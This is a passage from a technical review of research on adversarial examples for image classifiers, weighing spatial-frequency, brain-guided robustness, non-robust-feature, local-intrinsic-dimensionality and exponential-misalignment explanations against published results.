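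The same inequality can explain why compression failed at larger budgets. Suppose fine detail accounts for 40% of a perturbation's effect, and smoothing removes only that part. A perturbation that lowers the lead by 1.5m before smoothing lowers it by only 0.9m afterward, so the right label returns. The same pattern at five times the strength lowers the lead by 7.5m before smoothing and 4.5m afterward, so the wrong label stays, even though fine detail still accounts for 40% of the effect.

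A better test adds the rough and smooth parts of a perturbation to the clean image separately and compares the damage. Huang and colleagues did this and found that the more harmful part depended on the dataset. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) instead applies low-pass filters of different widths to whole attacked images. It concludes that perturbations against ordinary networks do harm at both high and low frequencies, while those against robust networks do harm mainly at low frequencies.

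### Are networks that rely on coarse detail more robust?

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, argued that robust networks are robust partly because they favour low frequencies. They started with two networks trained with recordings from animal brains. A ResNet18 learned to label greyscale CIFAR-10 images while learning to treat images as similar if they evoked similar activity in a mouse's visual cortex. A VGG19 learned Tiny ImageNet labels while learning to predict the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex.

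The table compares these networks with ordinary ones. The second column gives the average size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. The third gives the frequency, in cycles per pixel, below which half of the perturbation's power lies.

| Network | Smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.442 |
| ResNet18, with mouse data | 3.09/255 | 0.316 |
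| VGG19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.316 |
| VGG19, with monkey data | 2.64/255 | 0.306 |

Independent noise would have a half-power frequency of about 0.40, so the mouse data changed the ResNet18's perturbations from slightly rougher than noise to clearly smoother. The monkey data hardly changed the frequency, but the VGG19 then withstood perturbations 37% larger. Something other than frequency must have contributed to its robustness.

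Li and colleagues also built hybrid images from the coarse part of one photograph and the fine part of another from a different class. They raised the cutoff frequency between the two parts until the network switched from the fine part's label to the coarse part's. The mouse-trained ResNet18 switched at 37% of the highest frequency along a row, and the ordinary one at 53%. They also compared 17 networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 images and found that those with lower-frequency perturbations were generally harder to fool. One of these had a fixed blur in front of it.

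The same pattern appears without brain recordings. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) trains networks to respond alike to images with similar pixels, and these networks are also more robust and rely more on low frequencies. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) blurs images and removes some of their colour, and reports that accuracy on perturbed images is 12 to 25 percentage points higher.

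However, a network that relies more on low frequencies can also become more vulnerable to changes in them. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, training on noisy images and adding a low-pass filter all made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions but less robust to low-frequency ones. The network that Huang and colleagues trained only on low-frequency images was no more robust to PGD attacks.

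Even a strong correlation between low-frequency reliance and robustness does not show that the reliance causes the robustness. Adversarial training, for example, makes a network less sensitive in general, and the shift to lower frequencies may be only a side effect.

### The 2026 study of neurally guided networks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tried to separate the two. They began with ResNet18 networks guided by human brain activity, using a method from *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Each guided network has one output that learns to label the image and another that learns to match the activity a separate model predicts the image would evoke in one region of the human visual cortex. The seven guided networks each used a different region, from V1, where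 visual processing in the cortex begins, to TO, a much later stage. Four controls had no guidance, random signals as guidance, or brain responses to the wrong images.

They attacked the networks with PGD on 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, using seven ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, and measured robustness as the area under the accuracy curve. The guided networks were more robust than the controls, and guidance from later regions increased robustness more than guidance from earlier ones.

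To see which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues measured how the power of successful PGD perturbations was divided among octaves. They then correlated the changes in these shares, relative to the unguided network, with the gains in robustness. These are the correlations they discuss:

| Cycles per image | Pattern repeats every | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
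| Below 3.5 | More than 64 pixels | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | 16 to 32 pixels | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 4 to 8 pixels | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | 2 to 4 pixels | −0.81 |

The negative correlation for the finest detail fits the idea that relying on roughness makes a network vulnerable. But the sign changes several times between the coarsest and finest detail, so robustness does not simply increase as perturbations get smoother. The strongest correlation is for fairly fine detail, in an octave that earlier research found people need to recognise objects. The correlations come from only ten networks, and each network's shares must add up to 100%, so a rise in one octave forces a fall in another.

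Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on chosen frequencies. They did this by scrambling phases, which are the positions of the waves in an image:

φ′ = angle( M e^(iφ) + (1 − M) e^(iφᵣ) )

Here φ is a wave's original phase and φᵣ a random one. M is 1 for frequencies to keep intact, 0 for those to scramble, and in between near the border. Each wave keeps its strength, so a scrambled image has nearly the same power spectrum and squared-gradient energy as the original. The network therefore receives images about as rough as before, but the detail outside the chosen band carries no information about the label.

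In each version of the experiment, they replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with scrambled ones and trained five networks from different starting weights. The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks had come to rely more on the chosen frequencies.

Keeping only the 28-to-56 band intact made the networks less robust, and using more scrambled images reduced robustness further. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the correlation of 0.98. Keeping frequencies below 3.5 intact in some images and the 28-to-56 band in others also lowered robustness, even though this produced a frequency profile closer to that of the guided networks.

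A preference for low frequencies did slightly better. Shao and colleagues tried keeping only frequencies below 3.5, keeping what a blur of 1.5 pixels would preserve, and using a mixture of blur widths. Robustness was about the same as for ordinary networks or slightly higher. When they scrambled a single band and left the rest intact, robustness fell more for the frequencies below 3.5 than for the 28-to-56 band. Coarse information therefore seems necessary for robustness, but having more of it helps only a little. Ordinary filtering, which removes detail instead of scrambling it, did not improve robustness.

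For a fair comparison with the guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks from the same kind of pretrained weights. One of these, trained to rely on frequencies below 3.5, shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. Another, trained with the mixture of blur widths, shifted up to four times as far and was about as robust as the network guided by a region called LO. They conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a consequence of learning brain-like representations, and not the main reason for the robustness.

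This is convincing for the 28-to-56 band, where the intervention reversed the correlation, but less conclusive for low frequencies. LO is sixth in the list of seven regions, so if robustness rises in that order, the mixed-blur network matched or beat all but one of the guided networks. A low-frequency preference could therefore produce much of the same gain, though less efficiently. Scrambling may also have harmed the networks in ways that hid part of the benefit. All the networks were ResNet18s, and Shao and colleagues tested their robustness with PGD rather than AutoAttack.

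They also note that Li and colleagues had more success with a blur built into the network. A built-in blur changes both what the network learns and the gradient that an attack follows, so it is hard to tell which change made the network seem more robust.

### Does equally rough noise do as much harm?

Roughness helps far less in explaining the classifier's errors than in detecting adversarial examples. In tests by Sutton and colleagues, even random noise far rougher than an adversarial perturbation rarely fooled an ImageNet network.

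An even closer control is the perturbation's negative, −δ, which has exactly the same TV, squared-gradient energy, power spectrum and singular values as δ. If δ lowers the correct label's lead in a linear classifier, −δ raises it by the same amount, and this is roughly true of deep networks too when the perturbation is small enough. So δ can cause an error while −δ, which is equally rough, makes the network more confident in the right answer.

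The harm must therefore come from how the perturbation aligns with the classifier's gradient. Roughness can be part of the explanation only indirectly, if a particular network's gradient is itself rough. This seems true of many convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, but we would still need to explain why those networks are so sensitive to fine detail, and why attacks that use smooth perturbations or remove detail also succeed.

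### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers err because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is any function of the image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

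E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation the attacker can make:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Features that meet only the first condition are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using them because it doesn't account for attacks.

They supported this with two experiments on CIFAR-10. In one, they built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on it in the ordinary way was fairly robust. In the other, they perturbed each image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. An image that a person would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". The new network still classified clean test images with good accuracy, so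 the perturbations must have contained information useful for classifying ordinary images.

The definition does not refer to spatial frequency, and a fragile feature can be perfectly smooth. Suppose the average brightness of photographs varies with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, and one class is on average 10 levels brighter than the other. Brightness is a useful feature, with ρ = 0.1. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 8 levels changes this feature by 0.16 standard deviations, which is enough to reverse its relation to the label. Because the shift is uniform, the perturbation has a TV of zero.

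On this account, perturbations should be rough where faint fine detail predicts the label, and smoother where it does not. This fits the differences between datasets better than a general rule that attacks add roughness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as "always noise-like", but for Tiny ImageNet that description rests on example pictures rather than measured spectra. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small patterns tied to features people would recognise.

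The explanation may not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples use no predictive feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Such blind spots would not have to resemble anything in the training images, so we could infer little from the dataset about how rough the perturbations should be.

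### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, propose that adversarial examples lie just outside the region occupied by natural images, where there are many more directions in which to move. They estimate the number of directions around an image from the distances r₁ to rₖ to its k nearest neighbours in a set of clean images:

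LID = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )⁻¹

The score is high if the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, as happens in a space with many dimensions.

On CIFAR-10, a detector that used these scores from every layer of the network had an AUC of 0.99 against an optimisation-based attack. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size left the scores close to those of clean images. The scores separated attacked images only in the network's last, fully connected layers, whereas we might expect a difference in the pixels themselves if added roughness caused the high scores. This favours an explanation based on how the network processes the perturbation over one based on how it looks, although distances between whole images are not a sensitive measure of faint roughness.

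Adversarial examples don't need high dimensionality to fool the network either. Athalye and colleagues made examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, without designing them to evade the detector. These examples reduced the network's accuracy to 2% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Exponential misalignment

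Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the most recent of these explanations in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it.

To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They measure the dimension of the samples by the participation ratio

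d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances along the samples' principal components. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. In a simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid with d of the D possible dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image to the set includes the term (D − d)/6, so the distance shrinks as the set gains dimensions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, lower dimensions went with higher accuracy under attack, but even the most robust ones had a dimension of about 250.

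If a class's set is close in almost every direction, both rough and smooth perturbations should be able to reach it. An attack equally likely to move in any direction would have a flat spectrum, like the one Yin and colleagues found for PGD, and would therefore consist mostly of fine detail. Salvatore and colleagues also report a flat spectrum for the samples from ordinary networks, and a steeper one, closer to that of photographs, for robust networks.

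However, the starting noise already has a flat spectrum and a dimension of 3,072. For ordinary networks, the search moved the images only a short distance, so both results may largely reflect that noise. The short distance is better evidence for the theory, because searches that started from photographs moved the images slightly less.

The comparison with people is also uneven. A person still sees a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, and that noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people would call a cat must extend in far more directions than the set of photographs alone. Finally, most of the 18 networks came from research on adversarial training, which could have lowered the dimension and raised the robustness separately.
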